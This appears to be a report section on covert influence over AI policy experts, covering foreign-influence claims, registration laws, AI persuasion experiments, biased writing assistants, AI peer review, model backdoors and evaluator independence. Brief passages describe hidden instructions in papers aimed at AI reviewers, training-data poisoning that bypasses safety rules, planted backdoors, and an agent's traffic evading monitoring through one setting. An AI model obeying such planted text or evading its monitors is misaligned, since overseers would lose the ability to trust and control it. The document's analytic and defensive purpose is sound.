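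OpenAI gains if Americans associate local opposition to data centres with Beijing. It needs data centres, one of the two groups was part of a campaign against the company, and its president helps to fund a super PAC that opposes strict AI rules. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says China-Linked Accounts Fuel US Data Center Pushback* (2026) noted that the finding echoed what others in the technology industry had been saying. Only OpenAI can see the users' prompts, so outsiders have to trust its account of who they were. Its statement that hardly anybody noticed the posts is easier to believe, because a company trying to frighten people would have had reason to leave it out.

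### The claim that foreign money drives the opposition

A few weeks earlier, the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an American non-profit, had made a much bigger claim in *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). It argued that an "extensive, multiyear foreign influence campaign" was behind the opposition to American data centres, and divided the evidence into three parts.

The first is state media. Chinese outlets such as CGTN and *China Daily*, and Russia's RT, have run critical stories about American data centres, while China subsidises electricity for its own. This is hypocritical, but the outlets publish the propaganda under their own names.

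The second concerns Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai. The institute cites an estimate that he gave about $278 million to six American non-profits between 2017 and 2023. A 2023 New York Times investigation found that groups in his network shared staff, reprinted one another's articles and interviewed one another's representatives without disclosing the connection. One of these groups, the think tank Tricontinental, has argued since 2021 against American limits on selling chips to China. Singham told the newspaper that he did not take orders from any government.

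The third is money from European billionaires. The Swiss businessman Hansjörg Wyss's foundation gave $1,255,000 in 2024 to the charitable arm of Americans for Financial Reform. That group was one of more than 230 that signed a letter in December 2025 demanding a national moratorium on new data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a moratorium bill before Congress 107 days later. The institute thinks this speed points to coordination.

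Of the three, Singham's network comes closest to covert steering, because readers who saw two of its groups agree could not tell that the same man paid for both. This does not show that Beijing directs the groups. The institute argues that it does mainly because the groups say what Chinese officials say. But by the institute's own dates, Tricontinental was attacking American chip policy a year before Washington imposed the controls on AI chips, as one would expect if its people already held that opinion. Evidence of direction would be instructions, drafts that Chinese officials had altered, or a change of position that followed a change in Beijing's. Indian police have alleged that the Chinese government was the "ultimate paymaster" of a related news site, but the allegation alone does not prove it. A state could also finance such people without instructing them, as the CIA did with the non-Communist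 left, and then there might be no instructions to find.

The European part is weaker. Nobody suggests that Wyss acts for China, and his own foundation published the grant. Coalitions routinely write letters and then find a legislator to introduce a bill. The institute writes of its evidence that "None of this is hidden", which is largely true and a reason to call most of it open advocacy.

The institute also has a stake in the debate. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), an NPR article, describes it as mainly an advocate for the cryptocurrency industry, which runs large data centres. The institute openly campaigns for more American computing infrastructure. NPR found that the institute offered little direct evidence that a coordinated campaign existed or had much effect.

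Other sources also give reason to doubt that China is driving opposition to American data centres. In Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026), the industry groups that blamed China admitted they could not say exactly how many of the hostile posts came from there. A researcher in *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* says Americans are leading the online opposition. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role...*, points to two polls by the news site Heatmap. In August 2025 voters were evenly split on having a data centre near their homes, but by the following May 71 per cent were against it and 21 per cent in favour. Accounts that almost nobody reads could hardly have caused that shift. Masley concedes that small groups linked to Singham have helped block data centres in one or two places, so the foreign connection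 may have mattered locally.

House Republicans nevertheless cited the institute's report in a letter. Exaggerated claims of foreign steering can themselves mislead officials, who may then ignore residents' ordinary complaints about water and electricity.

### What registration laws require

The institute complains that no group in Singham's network has faced charges under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. This 1938 American law requires people who do political work, public relations or fundraising in the United States for a foreign principal to register with the Justice Department, report what they are paid and spend, and label what they publish, but it does not ban foreign influence. These duties apply if people act at the foreign principal's order or request, or under its direction or control, so agreeing with a foreign government, however closely, does not make someone its agent. Deliberately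 failing to register can bring up to five years in prison.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act has worked best on organisations that are easy to find. CGTN's American arm and *China Daily*, two of the outlets in the institute's report, had already registered. Prosecutors long neglected the law, bringing only seven criminal cases between 1966 and 2015, according to the Justice Department's inspector general. Among later cases, the best example of covert steering is Paul Manafort's. Manafort, once Donald Trump's campaign chairman, pleaded guilty in 2018 to a conspiracy that included unregistered lobbying for Ukraine. He had secretly arranged payments to former European politicians, who then defended Ukraine's government as though giving independent opinions.

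In February 2025 the Attorney General, Pam Bondi, told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under the law only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. The absence of charges against Singham's groups may therefore mean either that prosecutors lack evidence that a foreign government directs the groups, or that they no longer consider such a case a priority.

Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme began on 1 July 2025. Anyone a foreign state directs to influence British politics, for example by lobbying ministers or MPs, must register the arrangement within 28 days. A stricter tier covers nearly all activities that Russia or Iran directs, but it did not include China when the scheme started. People do not have to register a foreign grant that comes without instructions, or work for a foreign charity or university that no state controls. The American law is broader because it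 also covers people acting for private organisations and individuals abroad. There has been little time to enforce the British scheme.

Neither law does much against the operations in this section. The hackers who impersonated Parker would not have registered, and the Burke Institute's operators were in Russia. The Social Research Center's employees could not have declared a sponsor they didn't know about. The laws are more useful against people who knowingly act as intermediaries, such as consultants or think tank directors, because they have careers to lose.

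Laws requiring foreign agents to register can also frighten people who have nothing to hide. In 1951 the US government prosecuted the scholar W. E. B. Du Bois and four colleagues for not registering a peace group that had circulated an international petition against nuclear weapons. The judge acquitted them because prosecutors had not shown that the group was an agent of a foreign organization, but the group had closed long before then. In 2018 two Republican committee leaders in the House asked the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, whether it should register because of its work in China.

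AI safety researchers have similar reasons to worry, because many of them want American and Chinese scientists to discuss the risks together. The American law exempts genuine academic and scientific work, but not if the scholar engages in political activity for a foreign body. Read literally, the law might cover an American who briefed Congress on a joint paper at a foreign university's request. A federal appeals court said in 1982 that a "request" lies somewhere between a command and a plea, a definition vague enough that it could still worry a cautious university lawyer.

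Public suspicion can deter people even when no law applies. On 29 April 2026 Sanders held a panel at the Capitol on the dangers of AI. Its four speakers included two Chinese experts, Zeng Yi, who directs a Beijing institute on AI safety, and Xue Lan, who advises China's State Council. The Bitcoin Policy Institute called the event the culmination of an influence campaign. Both men spoke under their own names and hold posts that anyone can look up, so the audience could take them into account. Organisers could make this easier by reading out each speaker's government appointments at the start.

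## AI systems as an influence on the experts who study them

Registration laws cover people who act for a foreign state, but researchers now get much of their information from software. People who study AI use chatbots to search the literature, summarise papers and draft their own, so whatever influences a chatbot's answers can also influence the researchers. This could happen in three ways, with much more evidence for some than for others.

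People already try to steer experts with AI, as with the Russian institutes run with ChatGPT and the AI reporter that wrote to PauseAI. Large experiments have measured how well AI persuades. A developer could also build a slant into a model that experts use. Experiments show that a slanted writing assistant changes its users' opinions, but there is no well-documented case of a company secretly doing this to researchers. A model might also steer experts to pursue an aim of its own, though nobody appears to have documented this.

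Models also pick up slants from their training that nobody intended. These slants aren't covert steering, but they can mislead a researcher just as badly.

### Persuasion by conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on the subject, with almost 77,000 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, exchanged messages for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

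Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than one point. More than a third of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

A sponsor could do this with a small open model. In one experiment, such a model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, chose the one it predicted would persuade best. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

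Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with skilled people. The debaters in their experiments had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people, compared with a neutral chat:

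| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Online survey workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

AI's advantage in persuasion seems to come from volume. It wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the experimenters limited it to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people could hardly tell them apart.

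In a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. One conversation therefore does little lasting damage, but these experiments can't show what happens to somebody who consults the same model every working day.

### The University of Zurich's test on Reddit

Participants in these studies knew they were in an experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI on users of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, who did not know they were being studied. The forum has almost four million users, who post opinions and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. Its rules banned AI-generated comments.

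*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's summary, describes the method. For each post, AI models wrote 16 candidate replies, and another model compared them in a knockout tournament to pick the best. One of the team's accounts posted the winning reply after a delay of 10 minutes to three hours. In some cases a model first guessed the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts. A researcher read every comment before it was posted.

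The accounts replied to 1,061 posts, and the team analysed the 478 that users did not later delete. Replies that used personal details won a delta 18 per cent of the time and those that didn't 17 per cent, so personal details again made little difference. Replies from a model trained to imitate the forum's successful comments won 9 per cent of the time, and ordinary users' comments about 3 per cent. During the experiment, no user voiced a suspicion that AI had written the comments.

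The gap is large, but the comparison is weaker than in Hackenburg's experiments because the team randomly assigned posts to three kinds of AI reply, with no randomized group that got human replies. The AI accounts also invented life stories, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Users may have awarded some of the deltas for a false biography rather than a good argument.

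In April 2025 the forum's moderators published an account of the experiment, listed accounts involved, complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but said that it couldn't block publication and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. Reddit's chief lawyer then announced "formal legal demands" against the researchers (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The university told Engadget that the researchers had themselves decided not to publish the results (*Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, 2025).

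The moderators accepted research in principle, pointing out that they often help researchers who ask first and that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum. Their rules and complaints may deter a university, which has an ethics board and a reputation, but would not deter a hidden sponsor. In this case they took effect only after the experiment was over.

### Are experts harder to persuade?

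The studies of conversation tested persuasion on the public. AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points), but even the better informed were not specialists.

Requarth (2026) argues in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, published in the magazine The Transmitter, that specialists are overconfident. In one experiment, German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before choosing a sentence, and the number they rolled influenced their choice. In another, estate agents relied on a manipulated asking price as much as students did, but mostly denied it. Requarth's main point is that an expert can reject every bad suggestion from a chatbot and still come away asking different questions, because the chatbot determined which problem came up.

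This is plausible, but none of these experiments shows that AI can change a view a researcher has defended for years. Being swayed by an irrelevant number is a different kind of error. Requarth acknowledges that nobody has yet followed scientists who use AI in their own field to look for shifts they did not notice.

AI policy experts may be more exposed than most because their work covers so many subjects. An expert on computer chips may know little about treaty law, and is most likely to ask a chatbot about the law. Familiarity with AI may not help. In a study that Requarth describes, people answered law school test questions with ChatGPT's help. Those who knew more about AI were more confident about their results but judged them less accurately.

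### Writing assistants with a slant

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, describes two experiments with 2,582 people in all. Participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty while an AI assistant offered to complete their sentences with suggestions that favoured one side. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, a survey afterwards found that their opinions had moved towards that side by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. Most participants found the suggestions reasonable and balanced. Requarth reports that warning people beforehand did not prevent the shift, and that telling them afterwards did not undo it.

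*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation based on interviews with 19 people and records of 1,291 writing sessions. Writers often read the AI's suggestions before they had finished working out their own ideas, and then developed those suggestions. They felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

Experts who draft with AI may not edit much. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) asked 1,501 British adults for their views on political questions and used AI to turn each person's ratings, notes or draft into a paragraph. When asked to edit the paragraph until it reflected their opinion, participants changed it only 23 per cent of the time, and usually slightly. An expert who has to sign a paper has more reason to be careful than a survey participant. But the finding about people who rejected every suggestion is harder to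 dismiss, because it means that writing every word oneself is not enough protection.

### Invented authors in the academic record

AI has also entered the places where experts publish and judge one another's work. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) first asked models to invent experts and found that the models kept choosing the same names. Asked 30 times for a fictional expert, a 2025 version of Anthropic's Claude chose Elena Vasquez about two-thirds of the time, and a version of Google's Gemini chose Aris Thorne 93 per cent of the time.

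They then looked for these names in academic databases. On Zenodo, a repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, they found 1,655 papers that claimed to come from two journals that do not exist. The papers had publication dates from 2020 to 2023, but 99 per cent were registered in March and April 2026. The most frequent author was Elena Vasquez, with 77 papers. Brzozowski and Chung selected the papers by journal title, so some of the listed authors may be real even though the journals are not.

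These papers have real identification numbers, so academic search engines can pick them up automatically. There is little sign that experts have relied on them. One profile on the networking site ResearchGate had 35 papers, often with invented co-authors, and no citations. It is unclear who uploaded the Zenodo papers or what they hoped to gain. A sponsor could use the same method to give a false research institute a publication record, and would only need to choose less familiar names. *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) describes a company that sold AI-generated medical research as human work and named Elena Vasquez as its founder.

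### Machine-written reviews and posts

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, where reviewers decide which papers get in. Pangram, a company that sells software for detecting AI text, classed 21 per cent of reviews at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) as fully AI-generated. The average score was 4.4 in these reviews and 4.1 in those by human reviewers, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Pangram attributes the higher scores to chatbots' tendency to flatter people, but reviewers who have a chatbot write their reviews may be more generous anyway.

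An experiment at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gives better evidence. The conference randomly assigned some papers and reviewers either to a ban on AI or to rules that allowed limited help, such as polishing text. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) found that the conference accepted 27.0 per cent of papers under the ban and 26.5 per cent under the looser rules, and that average scores were almost identical.

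But many reviewers ignored the ban. Pangram's software classed only 52 per cent of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 37 per cent under the looser rules. In a survey, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the ban admitted to using AI. The experiment therefore compared two sets of rules, and many people used AI under both. It also measured averages, so it would probably not have detected a model that was unfair to papers on one subject.

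The organisers caught some offenders by hiding instructions in the papers that told any AI reading them to include two chosen phrases in its review. They rejected 497 papers whose authors had broken the ban as reviewers. A dishonest author could use the same trick by hiding an instruction to praise the paper.

Some conferences use AI openly in peer review. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that at ICLR in 2025, 27 per cent of reviewers who received AI feedback on their reviews revised them. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how one AI system reviewed each of 22,977 papers for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. These reviews were labelled as AI-generated, so human reviewers could take their source into account, but the same system could still influence the assessment of every paper.

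Position papers, which argue for what the field ought to do, are closest to policy advice. NeurIPS (2026), another leading conference, required people to write most of the text of these papers. Pangram's software flagged every passage as AI-written in 28.2 per cent of the submissions, compared with 8.2 per cent a year earlier, and the organisers rejected 178 papers. When they ran the software on shorter passages, which makes it less likely to catch AI text, the share fell to about 2 per cent. The rise between the two years is therefore better evidence than either year's figure alone.

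AI-written forum posts are harder to count. The EA Forum (2026), where effective altruists discuss AI among other subjects, began automatically labelling posts by their Pangram score in July. Its announcement doesn't include the number of posts that get each label. *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed* contains one user's suspicion that bots are signing up and posting by themselves, but no count.

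LessWrong requires authors to put AI-written text in marked blocks. In the comments on that rule, an established author said AI had helped substantially with several of their popular posts, including one on the future of interpretability research. A moderator replied that the site's detector would not have flagged any of them. The rules on both forums mostly concern who wrote the words. An author can still take a whole argument from a chatbot and write it out themselves, and the autocomplete experiment suggests some authors would do so without noticing.

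Pangram's software produced the figures for ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and the EA Forum's labels depend on it too. NeurIPS checked the software and found few false alarms, but any consistent error in it would affect all four.

### When everyone uses the same few models

Research fields correct mistakes because people make different ones. If nine experts judge a question independently and each is wrong one time in five, a majority will be wrong only about 2 per cent of the time. If all nine instead take their answer from one model with the same error rate, the majority will be wrong 20 per cent of the time. Their agreement would then mislead an official in the same way as agreement among groups that share a donor.

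The sponsor simulations showed that policymakers are safer when they consult more researchers. This protection weakens if the researchers use the same model to find papers, summarise them and judge the results. A hidden sponsor who altered that model could steer them without funding anyone or joining a committee. In a harmless example of this, unconnected people who asked AI for an expert got the same one, Elena Vasquez.

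Using a second model helps only if it has different faults, and it may not, because developers often train models on text that other models wrote. Brzozowski and Chung first noticed recurring names in models trained on Claude's output, where the name Dr Elena Rodriguez appeared in five unrelated subjects. A political slant might pass from one model to another in the same way.

AI companies' laboratories depend on these models most. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February. The estimate used ratings by Anthropic's models. Outside researchers also rely on models, on a smaller scale. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the factual claims that AI models had made. They also had professional fact-checkers count some of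 the claims, and the two counts agreed closely.

### Checking a model for secret changes

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish three kinds of hidden behaviour that someone might secretly introduce into a model. The first is a general political bias. The second is a back door, which makes the model misbehave only when a trigger appears, such as a particular phrase. The third is a secret loyalty, which makes the model work towards an attacker's goals in many situations without a trigger.

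An attacker doesn't need to work for the developer to tamper with its model. In 2025 a security researcher placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and this let users get around the model's safety rules. Researchers at Anthropic found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a back door in models of very different sizes. Banerjee and Aarne doubted that current models were capable enough to have a secret loyalty, but expected this might soon change.

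They recommend four kinds of check:

- The developer controls who can alter the model and keeps logs that nobody can tamper with.
- Auditors trace where the training data came from and filter out suspicious material.
- Testers question the finished model and, if they have access, examine its internal workings.
- Operators monitor what the model does in use, on the assumption that the earlier checks may have missed something.

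Banerjee and Aarne consider all four underdeveloped. Outsiders can usually do only part of the third, by questioning the model. Researchers could ask it to assess the same safety policy under the names of different companies, or ask models from rival developers the same question and investigate where the answers differ. They would need to repeat these tests for each new version.

Banerjee and Aarne think political bias is fairly easy to find this way. That is probably true of a general bias, such as support for the Chinese government. But a sponsor interested in AI policy might only want a model to slightly favor one testing method or company, and testers would have to think to ask about it. A back door is even harder to find, because testers could ask thousands of questions without hitting the trigger.

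Comparing a model with an earlier version can show that something has changed. Brzozowski and colleagues used such a method to find Dr Rodriguez from the probabilities a model gives to possible next words, without seeing its internal workings. The method can't show who changed the model, because the same slanted answer could come from a developer's decision, a stranger's documents or an accident of training. Investigators would need the company's training records to tell these apart.

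## Which protections have been tested, and with what result

Tax returns, court files and email archives exposed the earlier cases, though none of these were designed as defences against covert steering. The table lists the main cases and the number of years from the start of the steering, or from publication if the steering concerned a single document, until there was public evidence of it.

| Sponsor | Channel | Who noticed | Evidence | Years until exposure |
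|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | Secret money for the Congress for Cultural Freedom and the student association | A congressman, then reporters | Tax returns and a former insider | 15 to 17 |
| Cigarette makers | Research projects that lawyers chose | A smoker's lawyers and a judge | Company documents in a lawsuit | 26 |
| Cigarette makers | A Japanese study that lawyers managed | One of its investigators | His own copy of the data | 10 |
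| Sugar Research Foundation | A commissioned review (1967) | Academic researchers | The foundation's papers | 49 |
| Monsanto | A ghostwritten review (2000) | Lawyers suing the company | Internal emails | 17 |
| Food companies, through ILSI | Draft guidelines for China (2003) | An anthropologist | Interviews | 16 |
| Coca-Cola | Global Energy Balance Network | An obesity doctor, then reporters | Questions, then university emails | 1 |
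| NSA | Dual EC standard | Cryptographers, then reporters | The published algorithm, then leaked memos | 3 for the warning, 9 for the memos |
| Unknown | False identity in XZ Utils | An outside engineer | Odd processor use, then the code | 2½ |
| Russian operators | International Burke Institute | OpenAI | The operators' use of ChatGPT | Under 2 |
| OpenAI | Secret funding of FrontierMath | Epoch AI disclosed it | A note added to its paper | About a month |

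Reporters, lawyers and other outsiders made most of these discoveries, usually from records the sponsor had not expected them to read. Members of the affected field did so only when they could examine the material themselves. Cryptographers could study Dual EC because NIST had published it, and E. Yano had kept the data from the Japanese smoking study.

Exposure took a decade or more when the evidence was in private files or people's memories, and three years or less when outsiders could request emails or take the product apart. But the table can't include steering that left no records, so it probably makes records look more effective than they are.

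### Registering trials in advance

A researcher who measures ten outcomes and reports only the best one misleads readers much as a sponsor does by sharing results selectively. Registration makes this harder because researchers enter their main outcome in a public database beforehand, and anyone can later compare the plan with the published paper.

The best-known evidence comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements against heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8 per cent) published later. All of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, had registered before publication with ClinicalTrials.gov,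 a public database that grew out of a 1997 law.

Kaplan and Irvin checked several other explanations. A new drug is less likely to show a benefit against an effective treatment than against a placebo, but the share of trials using a placebo hardly changed (60 per cent before 2000 and 64 per cent after). Companies had contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more likely. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the main one. If the researchers had been free to present that measure as the main result, between 48 and 56 per cent of the later trials would have looked successful, close to the figure from before 2000. The range depends on whether the two trials that succeeded on their main measure were among the 12.

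Even so, Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. All of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so the effect of registration cannot be separated from that of other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, for example, which left new treatments less to add. The funding institute also took a direct part in nearly 80 per cent of the later trials, whereas researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. And because almost all trials of this size are published, the study provides little evidence on whether registration would stop a sponsor from suppressing a whole trial, as the Sugar Research Foundation suppressed its rodent experiments.

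Results elsewhere are mixed. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones, even after allowing for trial size and industry sponsorship. One possible reason is that companies registered their most promising trials early. *Preregistration in practice* also found no smaller share of positive results among preregistered psychology studies than among others, though the preregistered studies had larger samples.

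Registered reports, a stricter version of preregistration, have done better. A journal reviews the study plan and agrees to publish before anyone knows the result. According to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, these papers tend to contain fewer positive findings. When 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on 19 criteria, the registered reports did not score lower on any of them.

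The most likely explanation for the difference is enforcement. The heart institute was closely involved in its trials, and a journal that has accepted a plan can hold the researchers to it. A registry that nobody consults does little more than add paperwork. Registration takes little effort, but it cannot correct for a sponsor's choice of researchers or topics.

### Declaring who paid

Company-funded trials tend to favour the company's products. Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined 48 studies of such trials. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that industry-sponsored trials were more likely than others to find that a treatment worked and less likely to find harms. Cochrane's 2017 update covered 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials, and its results were similar or identical to those of earlier reviews,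 according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found no clear difference in results between trials that made their protocols public and those that did not. About 90 per cent of trials with a public protocol favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 84 per cent of those without one, a gap small enough to be chance. Among trials funded by companies alone, 279 of 303 (92 per cent) favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 85 of 106 (80 per cent) that had other funders as well. These figures may partly reflect companies choosing to test drugs that are likely to work.

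Analysts can make such comparisons because most trial reports name their funders, but the same information helps an individual reader less. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports experiments in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they disclosed this, their advice became more biased, and the people they advised did not discount it enough to compensate.

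The extra bias had two causes. Advisers who expected listeners to discount their advice exaggerated to compensate, and once they had given a warning, they felt morally freer to mislead. The same three researchers tested both mechanisms in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

An expert who writes to a minister has a reputation to protect, unlike a stranger in a laboratory. Some later experiments suggest that feedback, penalties and professional norms reduce the harm. But Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. This matters for expert communities, where most people with a conflict of interest believe what they say. A minister who reads that a think tank has industry funding still can't tell how much to discount its advice.

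Public filings have a much better record because their users can compare many cases. Misfiled tax returns let reporters match payments into the CIA's foundations with payments out. Funding statements let Cochrane compare thousands of trials. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. These two bodies of evidence suggest that people who write such policies should worry less about how each notice is worded for readers and more about whether somebody can search all the notices together.

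Filings don't work when nobody follows them up, and the press largely failed to follow up Wright Patman's disclosures about the CIA. Voluntary disclosure puts donors who comply at a disadvantage, because published grants are easier to criticise than hidden ones. Compulsory disclosure removes that disadvantage, though it can frighten innocent people, as foreign-agent laws have done.

### Paying without choosing

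Arm's-length funding lets a sponsor pay for research without choosing it. One of the main examples is the Health Effects Institute, which studies how air pollution affects health. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the world's vehicle makers fund it jointly. One committee handles the research and another reviews it, and both work independently of the sponsors and of each other.

The institute's best-known test involved the Six Cities study, in which Harvard researchers linked fine particles in the air to earlier death. When the agency used the study to justify stricter limits in the 1990s, industry groups demanded the raw data. The researchers had promised participants confidentiality, so Harvard asked the institute to arrange an independent reanalysis. A new team received the data and reported much the same link in 2000. Critics could not easily dismiss the result as biased toward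 regulators or manufacturers, because both funded the institute and had opposing interests.

The Health Effects Institute is one case, so it is weak evidence of how often such arrangements work. The tobacco industry's research council also had a board of respected scientists, and the companies' lawyers bypassed it. But unlike the institute, the council had no co-funder whose interests ran against the industry's.

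*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of financing independent checks and describes what can happen when the party under review chooses and pays the reviewer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies rated securities backed by risky mortgages as very safe, and investors believed them.

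An arm's-length body can also run out of money. The Oversight Board hears appeals against Meta's decisions on users' posts. Meta finances it through an irrevocable trust that began with $130 million over six years. The trust, not Meta, holds the members' contracts, and separate trustees must agree before a contract ends. The board still depends on Meta to refill the trust. The US body that oversees company auditors has more secure funding because the law requires companies to pay its fees and it can take legal action against those that don't. Such a system costs companies money whether or not anything is wrong, and it needs legislation, which may take years.

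### Keeping sponsors out

Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's commercial interests. In 2017 the organisation told governments not to work with the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which Philip Morris International had funded. The article does not bind universities or journals, and the United States has never ratified the treaty.

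Cochrane applies a similar principle to its reviews. A company with an interest in the subject may not fund the review, and most of the review's authors must have no financial ties to such companies. This fits the evidence that funding is correlated with conclusions. It is harder to show that the rule makes reviews more accurate, because it excludes sincere specialists along with hired ones, and the people excluded may know the subject best.

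Exclusion also means losing money and talent. Researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital, for example, lost a source of grants when the hospital barred the tobacco council's money. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a compromise used by the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology. A panel member with ties to a company may join the discussion but may not vote on recommendations that affect that company's products or those of a competing manufacturer.

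Exclusion rules don't work against sponsors nobody has identified, which is why British American Tobacco lobbied through a Brussels think tank. A ban also gives some sponsors a stronger reason to hide, because they can't participate openly. This doesn't justify admitting them, but it means a ban needs good records of who is behind each participant.

### Rules for AI evaluators

AI companies have begun to show a few outsiders the kind of records that tobacco researchers waited decades to see. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. METR had already tried this in March, when one of its staff spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its AI agents. In one test, changing a single setting let an agent's traffic avoid the monitoring altogether (Charnock, Williams and colleagues,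 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). Anthropic might have found such a flaw itself, but readers of its public reports could not have.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work with this kind of access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but thought they gave less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

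Evaluators follow different rules on taking money from AI companies. METR accepts no funding from them and no donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses a significant amount of free computing on their models. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone cause a biological disaster, charges some firms enough to cover its costs. It discloses these charges in its public reports and never lets payment depend on the result. Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should be paid fairly. Accepting company money may make evaluators want repeat business, but refusing it leaves them dependent on donors.

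The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, has tried to set common rules. More than 100 people signed its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It says AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings. It also says evaluators should keep full editorial control and have funding that would continue after an unwelcome report. The Forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, has a checklist that METR, SecureBio and others have begun to use.

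Bak-Coleman finds large gaps in this standard. The standard's checklist covers evaluators who work for the company or its direct competitors at the time of the evaluation, but not those who have just left or are about to join. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months. One evaluator in a METR assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet the checklist correctly recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. Readers could learn about the job talks only because METR went beyond the checklist and included them in its own list of disclosures, which is Bak-Coleman's source.

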